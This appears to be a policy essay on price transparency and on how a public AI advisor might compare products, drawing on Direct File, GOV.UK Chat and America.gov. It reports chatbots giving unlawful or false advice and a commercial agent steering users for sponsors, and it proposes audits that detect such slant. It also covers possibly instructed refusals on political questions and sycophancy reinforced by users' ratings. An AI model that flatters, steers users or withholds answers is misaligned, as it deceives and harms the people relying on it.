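In 2015 Israel began requiring supermarket chains to publish online the price of every item in their stores. *Price Transparency, Media and Informative Advertising* (Ater and Rigbi, 2019) found that prices then fell by 4% to 5% relative to four comparison groups. One group was similar products in drugstores, which didn't have to publish their prices. The more expensive chains made most of the cuts.

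Few shoppers used the comparison websites that private companies built from the data, but journalists could now easily compare hundreds of items across stores, and discount chains quoted the results in their advertisements. This is good evidence that a comparison can help people who never look at it. A public AI advisor could have a similar effect if Fund A advertised that the advisor recommended it over Fund B. But Israel got these results without a public comparison site, by making the chains publish their prices.

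Germany has required petrol stations to report every price change to a central database since 2013, and smartphone apps show the prices to drivers. *Whom to Inform about Prices?* (Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter, 2023) compares German stations with French ones and estimates that the policy lowered petrol prices by about 2.7% and diesel prices by 1.8%. The effect was strongest in the first five months and then settled at 1% to 2%. Local radio reports on the cheapest stations increased the effect.

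Chile tried much the same thing in 2012, when it made petrol stations post their prices on a government website within fifteen minutes of any change. The website covered Santiago first and the rest of the country over the next four months. Luco (2018), in *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?*, used this staggered start to estimate the effect, and found that margins rose by 9% on average. (The margin here is the gap between the pump price and the wholesale price plus taxes, so pump prices rose by a much smaller percentage.)

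### Why publishing prices can help buyers or sellers

Montag and colleagues explain the benefit to buyers with a model in which some drivers know every price and go to the cheapest station. The others stop at a station at random and pay what it charges, up to a limit. If v is the highest margin these drivers will accept and φ is the share of drivers who know the prices, then the average margin that drivers pay is

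v × (1 − φ)

Suppose v is 20 cents a liter. If 30% of drivers know the prices, the average margin is 14 cents. If an app raises their share to 50%, the average margin falls to 10 cents. With two stations, the average margin paid by drivers who still don't check also falls, from about 14.4 cents to 11.0 cents. They benefit because a station, unlike an AI agent's operator, can't single out the customers who don't check.

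Publishing prices can also help sellers keep them high. Two stations might each earn $1,000 a day at a high price. If one of them cuts its price, it earns $1,500 a day until the other notices and does the same. Both then earn $800 a day for 20 days before prices recover, which costs the first station 20 × $200 = $4,000. If its rival takes ten days to notice, the first station gains 10 × $500 = $5,000 before then, so the cut is worthwhile. If a website publishes the cut within a day, the station gains only $500 and does better to keep its price high. Both stations can reason this way without agreeing on a price.

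The effect on competition depends on whether buyers or sellers learn more from the published prices. In Germany, the big oil companies already had their stations check competitors' prices several times a day, so the new information mainly helped drivers. Diesel buyers drive about twice as far as petrol buyers and already knew more about prices, which would explain why petrol prices fell more.

In Chile, the effect varied with how often drivers looked at the prices, which Luco measured with location data from a smartphone app. Margins rose least where drivers searched a lot, and fell in some of those areas. Those areas were also richer, so the policy probably hurt poorer drivers most.

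Sellers may also take a long time to learn to use published prices to coordinate. In Perth, Australia, petrol stations have to tell the authorities the next day's prices. Luco cites research by Byrne and de Roos that found the stations took twelve years to learn to coordinate effectively through this system. A government that evaluated such a scheme after two years could have declared it harmless.

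This danger seems small for pensions. Companies can usually look up each other's fees already, so a public advisor that explained those fees would mostly inform savers. Publishing prices that sellers now keep from one another, such as individually negotiated quotes, would be riskier.

### What an AI advisor could do that a website can't

Someone who uses Victorian Energy Compare needs a recent bill and about ten minutes, and must then contact the new retailer. The comparison group in the Medicare experiment took an average of three hours to choose a drug plan. An AI advisor that can also act could do nearly all of this work. Once a household had given permission, the advisor could retrieve its electricity use, compare every plan each year and fill in the forms for the switch, so people wouldn't have to remember to compare plans themselves.

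If many households did so, the share of informed buyers could rise far above what any website has achieved. People who never think about electricity would in effect become careful shoppers, so retailers would find it harder to profit from their inattention. A commercial agent could save people just as much effort, but if it relied on commissions, it might compare only its partners' plans, as iSelect did.

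Sellers could still design their products to win the ranking. Energy retailers already inflate their base rates and then offer large discounts, some with conditions that customers are less likely to meet than they think. Suppose Plan X costs $1,500 a year, while Plan Y costs $1,700 before a 15% discount on every bill the household pays on time. A ranking that assumes every bill is paid on time puts Y first, at $1,445. A household that pays one of its four quarterly bills late would spend about $1,509 on Y, more than on X.

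Discounts can distort choices even when a site calculates the total correctly. In a survey experiment by the Behavioural Economics Team, 89% of people chose the cheapest of three plans, but only 86% did when a "special offer" flag appeared. A note explaining that the total already included the discount didn't significantly help.

An AI advisor could leave out the flag and estimate the discount from the household's payment record. But a retailer could then move the catch elsewhere, such as to a price increase after the first year. The retailer could also submit thousands of invented household profiles to the advisor to learn which terms win a recommendation. The agency running the advisor would have to keep revising its method, and it would be harder to hold to account if it kept the method secret.

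Some products are hard to rank even if nobody tries to game the ranking. In the Medicare experiment, the plans people chose cost them an average of $354 a year more than Plan Finder had predicted from the drugs they had taken earlier. For one person in ten, the difference was at least $1,872. An insurer could therefore rank well by charging little for the drugs someone takes now and a lot for drugs they might need later. An advisor could show a range of likely costs instead of a single figure, but it would have to estimate each person's chance of falling ill.

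Missing and mistaken data would also remain a problem. Energy Made Easy lists only plans open to new customers, so many users can't find their own plan on it. An AI advisor could read the plan's terms from the bill, but it couldn't look up prices that nobody publishes. iSelect was penalized partly for a programming mistake that understated some customers' electricity costs by about A$115 to A$140 a quarter. The mistake went unnoticed in its call center for 33 months, and 1,104 people bought the affected plans. An agent that switched people automatically could repeat such a mistake across far more households before anyone saw a bill.

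Sellers that expect to rank badly may also block the advisor, as platforms can with any outside agent. Israel, Germany and Chile got comprehensive price data because the law required sellers to provide it. An advisor that also buys for its users would need a further rule requiring sellers to accept its orders.

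## Can a public body build a good advisor and keep it running?

Laws can require sellers to give a public advisor their prices, but a government still has to build the service and keep it running. Governments have built digital services that work well and are popular, but whether a service survives hasn't depended on its quality. The American tax agency closed a free filing service after two tax seasons, even though nearly all surveyed users had praised it. New York City kept a chatbot online for almost two years after journalists found that it recommended illegal conduct.

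### Direct File's two seasons

Direct File was a website where Americans could prepare a federal tax return and file it with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for free. It resembled a public AI advisor in that it asked about a person's circumstances, worked out the answer and competed with companies that sell the same help. The IRS built it in-house and opened it in stages, unlike healthcare.gov, the government insurance website that crashed within two hours of its launch, according to Brookings' *The battle over Direct File*. Direct File covered 12 states in 2024 and 25 in 2025, and handled only fairly simple returns.

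In 2025, 94% of users who answered a survey rated the IRS's Direct File service excellent or above average, according to Route Fifty's *Direct File is 'beloved by its users,' internal IRS report says* (2025). An audit by the Treasury's tax inspector general, *Direct File Activity for the 2025 Filing Season* (TIGTA, 2026), found that the IRS rejected 12% of the service's submissions that year, down from 27% in its first year.

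The survey probably makes Direct File look better than it was because it left out people who gave up. Of the 751,000 people who signed in during the 2025 season, 59% never filed a return through it. Some found that it didn't cover their state or their kind of income, and others ran into technical problems. Route Fifty also reports that only 30% of the 2024 users came back the next year.

*Direct File usage and cost levels* (Zucker and Given, 2026) puts take-up at 0.9% of eligible taxpayers in both seasons. (Given led the product at the IRS.) The table shows the paper's figures and its projection of what would have happened if the government had kept supporting the service.

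| Filing season | Eligible taxpayers | Returns filed | Take-up | Total cost | Cost per return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, actual | 15.4 million | 140,000 | 0.9% | $24.6 million | $176 |
| 2025, actual | 32.2 million | 300,000 | 0.9% | $41 million | $137 |
| 2026, projected | 52.8 million | 2.7 million | 5% | $61.6 million | $23 |
| 2028, projected | 77.6 million | 9.3 million | 12% | $114.4 million | $12 |

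(The Treasury puts the cost of the first season at $31.8 million, which includes an earlier feasibility study. All these totals leave out some support from other parts of the government.)

The projected cost per return falls so steeply because most of the cost is fixed. Zucker and Given assume $40 million a year for technology and $8 per return for customer service, so

cost per return = $40 million / number of returns + $8

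A public AI advisor would have similar economics. Each answer would add some computing cost, but collecting data on every pension fund and testing the advice would cost about the same for ten thousand users as for ten million.

Whether $137 per return was too much depends on what users would otherwise have paid. Zucker and Given compare it with $160, the average cost of filing a return. Direct File would cost less than that if it handled more than about 263,000 returns a year. This comparison is probably too favorable to Direct File, because simple returns cost less than average. *Commercial tax-prep companies lost out on $5.6 million in fees* (Hussein, 2024) reports a government estimate of the fees that companies lost during the pilot, which works out to about $40 per return. By that measure, Direct File would have needed 40 / (40 − 8) = 1.25 million returns a year to pay for itself, though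 users may also have saved time or claimed credits they would have missed.

The growth projection is optimistic, and it comes from people who want the service back. It assumes that the IRS would have started presenting Direct File as the default way to file. In 2025 the agency was so careful to stay neutral that its page on free filing swapped the order of Direct File and a private alternative every minute (Zucker and Given, 2026, *IRS and private providers*). Still, public filing tools can become popular. Australia's served 36% of taxpayers five years after a relaunch, and Germany's serves about 74%.

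Being free isn't enough to attract people. Free File, the private alternative to Direct File, lets most taxpayers use commercial software at no charge, but after more than twenty years only about 3% of those eligible use it. Taxpayers tend to stick with the software that has their data from last year. Half of Direct File's returns came from people under 35, who have had less time to form the habit. A public advisor might likewise do best with people choosing their first pension.

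### How Direct File closed

In December 2024, 29 Republican members of Congress asked the incoming president to eliminate Direct File. Over their careers, they had received nearly $2 million from TurboTax's maker, Intuit, from H&R Block, and from associated lobbyists and trade groups, according to Roosevelt Forward's *How the Trump Administration Made Tax Filing Harder—and More Profitable* (2026). Intuit also gave $1 million to the inauguration fund. Many Republicans oppose government tax preparation on principle, so the money doesn't prove that the companies decided the outcome.

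The new administration didn't promote Direct File in 2025, according to Thomson Reuters' *Most Direct File Users Had Positive Experience This Tax Season*. In February, news outlets reported that the service was already gone, and in March the team got orders to stop development. The Department of the Treasury then suspended it, citing low participation and high cost in its *Report on the Replacement of Direct File* (2025). The government had helped cause both problems, but the Treasury could fairly point out that Free File handled nine times as many returns at little public expense.

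Direct File handled only 0.2% of all returns in its second season, too few to win the popular support that Sitaraman and Alstott think protects public services. A public AI advisor would face the same danger in its first years, when it would cost the most per user and few voters would miss it.

Direct File could return. The IRS released much of the service's code, although several of the main developers have left government, according to 404 Media's *The IRS Tax Filing Software TurboTax Is Trying to Kill*. Warren and Sherman's *The Direct File Act of 2026* describes a bill that would bring the service back. More than 150 lawmakers supported the bill when it was introduced, according to Renteria's *Statement from Code for America CEO Amanda Renteria*. A law would protect the service better than an agency's decision did, but Congress could still refuse to fund it.

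### Commercial prices while Direct File ran

There seems to be no study of whether Direct File made commercial tax software cheaper, and Intuit's accounts show little sign that it did. Intuit (2025) reported that revenue in its consumer tax division rose 10% in the year to July 2025 while the number of TurboTax returns fell 2%, so revenue per return rose about 12% (1.10 / 0.98 = 1.12). Intuit (2026) expected average revenue per online user to rise about 11% in the next season, the first without Direct File.

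These figures are a poor measure of prices, because many customers moved to a more expensive version that includes help from human experts. Direct File was also too small to affect the figures much, since its 2025 returns were less than 1% of TurboTax's 39.2 million.

Intuit lost about a million users of its free version in 2024, but Direct File can't have taken most of them, since it accepted only about 140,000 returns that year. The losses also continued after Direct File closed. Intuit expected its nonpaying customers to fall from 8 million to 7 million in 2026, and its chief executive told investors "We lost on price" among people earning less than $50,000, according to Insider Monkey's *Intuit Inc. (NASDAQ:INTU) Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. The company now plans new prices for people with simple returns. Private rivals seem to have put the pressure on Intuit that supporters had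 hoped Direct File would.

Investors may have expected more from a larger public service. Shares in Intuit and H&R Block fell in November 2024 when the incoming administration's efficiency department raised the idea of its own free tax-filing app. This fits Roosevelt's view that the threat of public competition can matter before a public service exists, although a lower share price doesn't show that either company would have cut its fees.

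### Two chatbots on bought models

New York launched the MyCity chatbot in 2023, on Microsoft's cloud platform, to answer business owners' questions. In 2024 the news sites The Markup and THE CITY found that it advised landlords on how to discriminate against tenants with federal housing vouchers. It also told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips, according to Vice's *Zohran Mamdani Discontinues NYC’s Troubled Chatbot*.

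New York City left its malfunctioning chatbot online. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that the commissioner whose department worked on the tool had said government couldn't "lose that kind of trust even one time". A manager at the contractor said the team had worked through concerns as they came up, "but not as a means to slow things down".

Building the foundations of New York City's AI chatbot cost nearly $600,000, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to Kill the NYC AI Chatbot* (2026). City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani called the chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026 while explaining a $12 billion budget gap, and then shut it down. The chatbot was a small part of a digital program on which the city had spent $100 million. The NYC Comptroller's *Audit Report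 on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* concluded that the city had managed both the program and its contractors poorly.

New York has since begun placing teams of technologists inside its agencies, which is closer to how the IRS built Direct File. According to *Mayor Mamdani Launches "Public Interest Technology (PIT) Crew"* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026), the first team will build a complaint portal to help enforce the city's rules on canceling subscriptions.

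Britain's GOV.UK Chat also runs on a bought model, but the Government Digital Service tested it for much longer before a wide release. Development began in 2023, and more than 10,000 people asked 26,000 questions in two public pilots (Government Digital Service, *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat*, 2026). Its assessed accuracy rose from an early 76% to 90% (Public Sector Network, *AI is exposing the organisation*). It answered 88% of the questions within its remit (Government Transformation, *GDS reports improved accuracy and user satisfaction in GOV.UK Chat pilots*). If the 90% refers to the answers it gave, about 79% of those questions got an accurate answer (0.88 × 0.90). Most of the rest got no answer, which is usually safer than a wrong one.

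The agency graded its own chatbot. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group's *New GOV.UK chatbot* reports mixed results from putting common tax questions to it in May 2026. Deployment is still limited. Users have to opt in through an app that, according to Civil Service World, had 563,000 registered users in May, less than 1% of the population. In August, the Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) still called the chatbot "an experimental AI tool". The agency wants it to move eventually from giving answers to "performing actions", according to Biometric Update's *Chatbots to assume active role in government operations*.

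GOV.UK Chat's advantage over MyCity probably comes partly from models improving a great deal between 2023 and 2026. But the British team also waited for evidence that its chatbot worked, and it now monitors live conversations so that staff can review possible problems, according to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

Even 90% accuracy would be too low for an advisor that moves a worker's $50,000. A public advisor could avoid many mistakes if ordinary software calculated the fees on Funds A and B from an official list and the AI model only interpreted the question and explained the result.

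A government could also help people who never open its app by publishing official information in a form that commercial assistants can read, as Governing's *AI Is the New Front Door to Government. The Bots Need Help* recommends. Marin County in California is starting to check how often AI tools cite its pages. Publishing information this way is inexpensive, and a public list of fund fees would help any agent designed to give good advice. But it would not stop an agent that had the right fees from recommending Fund B anyway.

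### Training, buying or downloading a model

The main example of a publicly trained model is Apertus, which Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, describe. Two Swiss public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built it with the national supercomputing center and trained it on the center's existing machine. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, or weights, and it learned from about 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. A common rule of thumb gives the computing power this took:

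operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴

If each chip did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and cost $3 an hour to rent, the run would take about 4.4 million chip-hours and cost roughly $13 million. That is a third of what Direct File's technology cost each year, but salaries and failed experiments would add a lot to the $13 million.

Many governments could therefore afford to train a decent model once. Keeping up is much harder, because companies keep releasing better ones. The telecom company Swisscom offered Apertus to business customers when it came out. Sanders and Schneier admire Apertus but concede that it "doesn't seriously compete" with the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models on performance benchmarks. They consider it far ahead on transparency and compliance with European rules, including copyright. Those qualities matter for public policy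 but don't help the worker choose a fund.

Buying access to a commercial model makes a public advisor as good as its competitors from the first day. But the supplier may raise its price, change its terms or withdraw the model. GOV.UK Chat's move from OpenAI's technology to Anthropic's shows that a public body can change suppliers, as long as its own staff have kept the test questions and can use them to check the new model. A city that leaves this testing to a contractor could find it much harder to switch.

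A public body can also download an *open-weight* model, one whose developer lets anyone run a copy, and put it on servers it controls. Nobody else can then alter or withdraw that copy. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best commercial ones, and the public body would depend on developers to keep releasing new versions. It would also need staff to run the servers.

Training a model looks like the worst use of a limited budget for a public advisor on what to buy. The money would do more good if spent on complete price data and testing, which an advisor needs whichever model it uses. The advisor could run on a commercial model and keep a tested open-weight one in reserve in case of problems with the supplier. None of these measures would have kept Direct File running, because it depended on the support of the government of the day.

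### A nonprofit advisor

Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that has tested products since 1936, doesn't depend on that support. In June 2024 it launched AskCR, an AI advisor that answers questions about products such as cars, refrigerators and strollers. AskCR cites its sources, and people check evaluations of its answers, according to Consumer Reports' *Making Conversation*. *Two Million Questions in AskCR* reports that the advisor took 16 months to reach its first million questions and seven more to reach its second, so average monthly use rose from about 62,000 questions to about 143,000. That is a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's use, but far more than GOV.UK Chat handled in its pilots.

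AskCR started with decades of test results and a reputation for independence, which a new public advisor would lack. Its growth shows that people will use such a service, but not that they buy better products as a result. AskCR doesn't cover choices like the one between Funds A and B.

Consumer Reports takes no advertising and gets much of its money from members and donors. But it can earn commissions from retailer links on its website, so it doesn't fully meet the strict definition of a public AI advisor. This conflict of interest is milder than a $300 payment from Fund B, because a retailer may pay about the same whichever refrigerator the reader buys, though it pays nothing if the reader follows advice to keep the old one.

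Consumer Reports is also working with Stanford's Digital Economy Lab on agents that would act for consumers and be "loyal by design", according to its *What Happens When an AI Agent Works for You?*. Consumer Reports' *Building Trusted AI Agents for Consumers* says that people from Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI took part in a workshop on prototypes. If those companies adopted the resulting standards, the project could improve agents that people already use. So far it is a research project, and the companies are free to ignore it.

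### An advisor that is months behind

Zucker and Given argue that a revived Direct File could also give the IRS an "answer key" for checking commercial tax software. The agency would enter the same invented taxpayer's details into both and compare the returns. Without Direct File, this job would take hundreds of employees working by hand. The agency could also check whether the software leads people to the credits they are entitled to. In 2021, many commercial products made it easy to miss a credit meant for people who hadn't received their pandemic payments. Building Direct File also forced the agency's lawyers to settle several points of tax law for the first time, because the software needed an answer.

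Tax law gives most of these questions one correct answer, and Direct File followed fixed rules. An AI advisor makes its own mistakes. Suppose a public advisor is right on 90% of 1,000 questions, about the accuracy GOV.UK Chat reached in its trials. An honest commercial agent with a newer model is right on 95%. A second commercial agent is just as capable but steers users to wrong answers on 100 questions it would otherwise have got right, so it is right on 85%. If the public advisor's mistakes are unrelated to the agents', the comparison comes out as follows.

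| Out of 1,000 questions | Honest agent | Steering agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent right, public advisor wrong | 95 | 85 |
| Agent wrong, public advisor right | 45 | 135 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 15 |

A regulator that treated the public advisor as always right would accuse the honest agent of 140 mistakes, and 95 of those accusations would be false. Of its 220 accusations against the steering agent, 85 would be false. The public advisor therefore can't prove on its own that an agent gave a wrong answer. But it can narrow the steering agent's answers that experts need to check from 1,000 to 220.

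The regulator can learn more by looking at who benefits from the disagreements. Suppose sponsors sell the right product in a third of cases, and honest mistakes also favor them a third of the time. The honest agent will then pick a sponsor's product in about 33% of its disagreements with the public advisor, compared with about 62% for the steering agent. If the public advisor's model falls further behind and is right only 80% of the time, the steering agent's figure is still about 54%. The regulator can therefore detect a slant even with a mediocre public advisor, as long as the advisor's own mistakes don't favor the same sellers. The regulator would need to know who the sponsors are and allow for brand preferences that models pick up in training.

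How far an advisor can lag behind newer models therefore depends on the question. A year-old model could compare the fees on two index funds. But when a family is choosing health insurance, a newer model might notice an exclusion that the older one missed, and the public advisor could mark down a better recommendation than its own. A regulator could limit this problem by updating its model before each round of tests, which is easy if it buys the model. A public advisor that has to compete for users must meet a higher standard, because people who get one bad answer may never use it again.

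## Whose interests would a public advisor serve?

Even if a public advisor takes nothing from Fund B, its operator has interests of its own. A government wants to win elections and control its spending, and a nonprofit wants donations. These interests can conflict with what a user needs to hear. The American government's new chatbot had this problem on its first day.

### America.gov's first two days

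President Trump launched America.gov on September 29, 2026. Its chatbot draws on about 29,000 federal websites and links to its sources. It runs on Google's Gemini and on Grok, from Elon Musk's SpaceX. A White House team called the National Design Studio built the site, and the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's property and purchasing, operates it (Scribner, *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website*, 2026). America.gov explains federal services but does not advise on purchases. It can tell the worker how to replace a Social Security card, but not whether to pick Fund A or Fund B.

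The chatbot soon contradicted the president. When the Associated Press asked about the 2020 election, it replied that official sources "do not show that widespread fraud changed the 2020 presidential election outcome". But it began refusing such questions while the president was still on stage, according to *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (ABC News, 2026). *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) follows its answers through the rest of the day. *Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6* (Lotz, 2026) and *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026) describe the day after.

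| When | Subject of the question | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday morning | The 2020 election, grocery prices | Contradicted the president |
| During the launch speech | The election, the president's impeachments and felony conviction | Refused |
| Tuesday afternoon | Grocery prices | Refused |
| Tuesday evening | Similar questions | Answered again |
| Wednesday, about 9:15 a.m. | The election, the 2021 attack on the Capitol, Barack Obama's birthplace | Refused some users, answered others |
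| Wednesday | Inflation under Joe Biden | Contradicted the president |
| Wednesday, late afternoon | The election, the Capitol attack, Obama's birthplace | Answered again |

The White House said only that updates would continue in order to provide "the most accurate and reliable federal information and resources". It neither confirmed nor denied that someone had changed the chatbot's instructions, which the government hasn't published. The General Services Administration didn't immediately answer Lotz's questions about the instructions, and the chatbot replied that it couldn't share them.

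There are innocent explanations. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, told Lotz that a model may answer or refuse a borderline question by chance, and Gemini and Grok may treat the same question differently. The site also stores some answers and reuses them for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, agreed that chance could be the cause, but said the rules could also be making the answers "ideologically aligned with what the president or his party wants".

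Chance is a good explanation for Wednesday morning, when users in different places got different answers and rewording a question sometimes changed the result. A change of instructions better explains Tuesday's refusals, which began during the speech and extended to grocery prices, the kind of official statistic the site exists to supply. But an administration determined to silence the chatbot is unlikely to have let it contradict the president on inflation the next day. Perhaps someone hastily added a rule against political subjects and then loosened it. Such a rule needn't be partisan, though the winner of an election is a matter of public record.

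Whose interests America.gov serves will matter more from early 2027, when the site is due to start handling applications. *America.gov Is Live. Here's What It Can (and Can't) Do* (Kniep, 2026) describes previews in which users let the site collect their records from several agencies and then enroll in Medicare or apply for a passport. The president's order requires every federal service with more than 100,000 users a year to connect to the site, except for tax and national security services. Anyone can look up who won the 2020 election, but a person who never hears about a benefit may not know to look for it.

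### Political instruction

A politician could influence a public advisor most quickly through its system prompt. Making the advisor refuse to answer is the safest way to interfere, because a refusal contains no false statement. For advice on purchases, the most likely instruction is to omit something. Few ministers care which index fund a worker picks, but an industry will fight hard against a public service that threatens its income, as companies did when they lobbied against Direct File. Under that pressure, a minister could quietly remove annuities from the subjects the advisor covers.

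Politicians can also change the sources a public advisor relies on. The America.gov chatbot's reliance on official records at first protected it from political influence, because those records contradicted the president. The Straits Times reported that the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found the chatbot's early answers generally rested on evidence. But relying on official records also makes the chatbot repeat whatever officials later write in them.

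In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder (2026) asked the chatbot 37 questions for CBS News, on subjects including autism and vaccines. Its answers cite agencies run by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. One of them, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, rewrote its page on autism in November 2025 to say that "vaccines do not cause autism" wasn't an evidence-based claim, even though large studies had found no link. A chatbot could mislead a parent by quoting that page accurately, with a link, and an auditor who read only the system prompt would find nothing wrong.

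The best protection is to base advice on data that outsiders can check. For example, fund companies file their fees with regulators, so outsiders could easily expose a false fee in the advisor's answer. On disputed subjects, the advisor could cite independent sources beside the official ones and keep earlier versions of official pages.

### When the government saves money on the answer

A government has a more direct conflict of interest when someone asks about benefits. Suppose it refuses 10,000 people a benefit worth $5,000 a year. If the public advisor tells them clearly that they can appeal, 3,000 do and 1,200 win, which costs the government $6 million a year. If the advisor mentions appeals only at the end of a long answer, 1,000 appeal and 400 win, which costs $2 million a year. The second answer contains nothing false, but it saves the government $4 million a year, or $400 for each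 person refused, which is more than Fund B's $300 commission.

The people who run the advisor wouldn't keep that money, and the legislators who created the benefit presumably want people to claim it. There is also no evidence that America.gov plays benefits down, and its plans for Medicare should make enrollment easier. But officials often face pressure to reduce spending. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes an order that told agencies to share and combine their records to find waste, fraud and abuse. An office with a target for overpayments but none for unclaimed benefits has a reason to prefer answers that discourage people from claiming.

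Taxes create the same conflict, since the agency that explains a deduction collects more if people don't take it. The United States has a partial remedy in the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the tax agency that helps people in disputes with the agency. In 2026 the service found that staff cuts had made help harder to get (Newhouse, 2026, *Despite taxing year, IRS watchdog reports mostly smooth filing season*).

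A state may also offer products of its own. A public advisor in Sweden would have to compare AP7 Såfa with private funds, and one in Britain would have to judge NEST. America.gov has already come close to this. Scribner reports that when Axios tried one of the site's suggested questions, about investing in a child's future, the site replied that it couldn't give investment advice and then mentioned Trump Accounts, a government savings program for children. Mentioning a federal program is within the site's remit, but some parents would take it as a recommendation.

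An advisor's errors can reveal this kind of conflict if they mostly favor the government. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, treat public bodies as agents of the public that may use secrecy to serve themselves, and propose examining which errors an automated system makes as well as how many. A tester could invent 500 people who qualify for a benefit and 500 who don't. If the advisor wrongly discourages 60 of the qualified people and wrongly encourages 15 of the others, its error rates are 12% and 3%, an imbalance that favors the government.

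That wouldn't prove bad faith, because an advisor may be cautious to avoid raising false hopes. Under Cofone and Strandburg's proposal, a strong imbalance would create a presumption that the operator must disclose more, and the operator could rebut it. The test works without access to the system prompt, which makes it the best safeguard for ordinary questions about benefits. Someone who wants to challenge a decision also needs an advisor outside the agency that made it.

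### Bias from suppliers

A government that buys an AI model also gets any political slant it has. In *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?*, Frazier and Reddie (2026) cite Washington Post tests in which only two leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, gave ideologically neutral answers to policy questions most of the time. Under a presidential order, federal agencies must choose truthful and neutral models, but Frazier and Reddie find it unclear how slanted a model can be before an agency must reject it.

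A commercial slant could matter more than a political one, which would make little difference to a comparison of index funds. Google sells phones, and a public advisor that ran on Gemini might be asked to recommend a phone. There is no evidence that Gemini favors Google's products in government services, but models can favor certain brands even when no company has paid for it. A tester can check for this by swapping the brand names on two phones and counting how often the recommendation follows the name instead of the features.

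A government can also hand over nearly everything to its supplier. A Super Bowl commercial promoted the American health department's nutrition chatbot, but the government website sent visitors to Grok, according to IBTimes UK's *RFK Junior Under Fire After MAHA AI Chatbot Suggests Best Food Options*. Grok advised users on which foods were suitable for inserting into the rectum. Ynetnews' *White House embarrassment* reports that it also cited fake studies. A government that only redirects users has no chatbot instructions of its own to fix and may not see the answers.

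Frazier and Reddie want the public to have a say in which models government uses. In their plan, a panel of citizens chosen by lot would work through hypothetical cases, and agencies would favor models whose conclusions and reasons came closest to the panel's. They admit that a model could score well by sharing the public's mistakes. They also say ordinary citizens have little to offer on some subjects, such as the fiduciary rules for retirement plans. To answer the worker's question, an advisor should know more about fees than the public does, so tests with known answers would be more useful than a panel. A panel could help with value judgments, such as how strongly an advisor should warn people about risk.

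### One mistake, many users

A public advisor installed on every phone could give everyone the same wrong answer, whereas if five companies' agents each make different mistakes, any one mistake reaches only some of the public. Storing answers for reuse, as America.gov does, makes a shared mistake more likely because one bad reply can go to everyone who asks the same question over the next two hours.

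Many people already act on what chatbots tell them. George Washington University's *New Studies Raise Red Flags About Using AI Chatbots for Medical Advice* cites survey data in which one in four Americans used AI for health information and about 14 million had skipped seeing a health care provider because of a chatbot's advice. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* describes a February 2025 audit in which half of the medical answers from five chatbots, including Gemini and Grok, were inaccurate or incomplete. Models have improved a great deal since then, but an advisor that gave 100 million answers a year and was right 99% of the time would still give a million wrong ones.

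A second opinion protects people only if the two advisors make different mistakes. Suppose the public advisor and a commercial agent are each wrong on 5% of questions. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of questions. If they run on the same model and share 80% of their mistakes, both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.8 = 4%. A government that buys the most popular model therefore gives up much of the advisor's value as a check on commercial agents.

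With a central service, one repair fixes the answer for everybody. It is harder to reach people who have already acted on the wrong answer, especially if the operator deletes their conversations to protect their privacy. Users could choose to leave a contact address when they ask about a large decision. To limit the damage from errors, the operator can release changes to a small share of users first and have a model from another supplier check the most consequential answers. The operator also needs a rule for when to switch the service off. New York's MyCity chatbot kept giving wrong legal advice because the city left it online.

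### What the government could learn from the questions

Good advice often depends on private facts. A worker who asks about a pension might mention an illness, a divorce or some undeclared income. Companies collect such details too, and many say they use conversations to train their models, according to ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026). But a company, unlike a government, can't stop someone's benefits or prosecute them.

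America.gov's privacy page says the site doesn't track users or save conversations, and people can ask questions without signing in. *America.gov Is Anonymous Until It Isn't* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) points out that the order behind the site also makes Login.gov, the government's identity service, the way to sign in. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes a policy requiring Login.gov for most public-facing services. Proof of identity makes sense for a passport application. The order says it won't create a central system of records, but Bureaucracy Times notes that one login could open records at many agencies, and that the order doesn't specify what trace each login would leave.

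The 2025 order on sharing records gave officials broad access to agencies' unclassified data, including data from state programs with federal funding, to look for fraud. Nothing suggests that investigators have used conversations with America.gov. But a later president could change the policy without Congress's approval, and people who fear that may avoid asking the site for advice. They may be the people who need it most, such as someone who isn't sure whether they must report a few hours of paid work to the benefits office.

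The strongest safeguard is to delete advice conversations promptly, because an operator can't hand over records it no longer has. The advisor could also keep anonymous advice separate from applications that require a login, so that a worker could ask whether an appeal was worthwhile before signing in to file it. A law could prohibit investigators from using any records that remained.

### Flattery

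Managers of a public advisor have no sales to report, so they may report user satisfaction instead. This gives them a reason to prefer an advisor that agrees with people. If the worker says a friend recommended Fund B, a reply calling B a solid choice may get a better rating than one explaining that B could cost the worker $42,000.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. The company later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. A public body could get a model with the same flaw from its supplier, then make the flattery worse by using satisfaction surveys to choose between versions.

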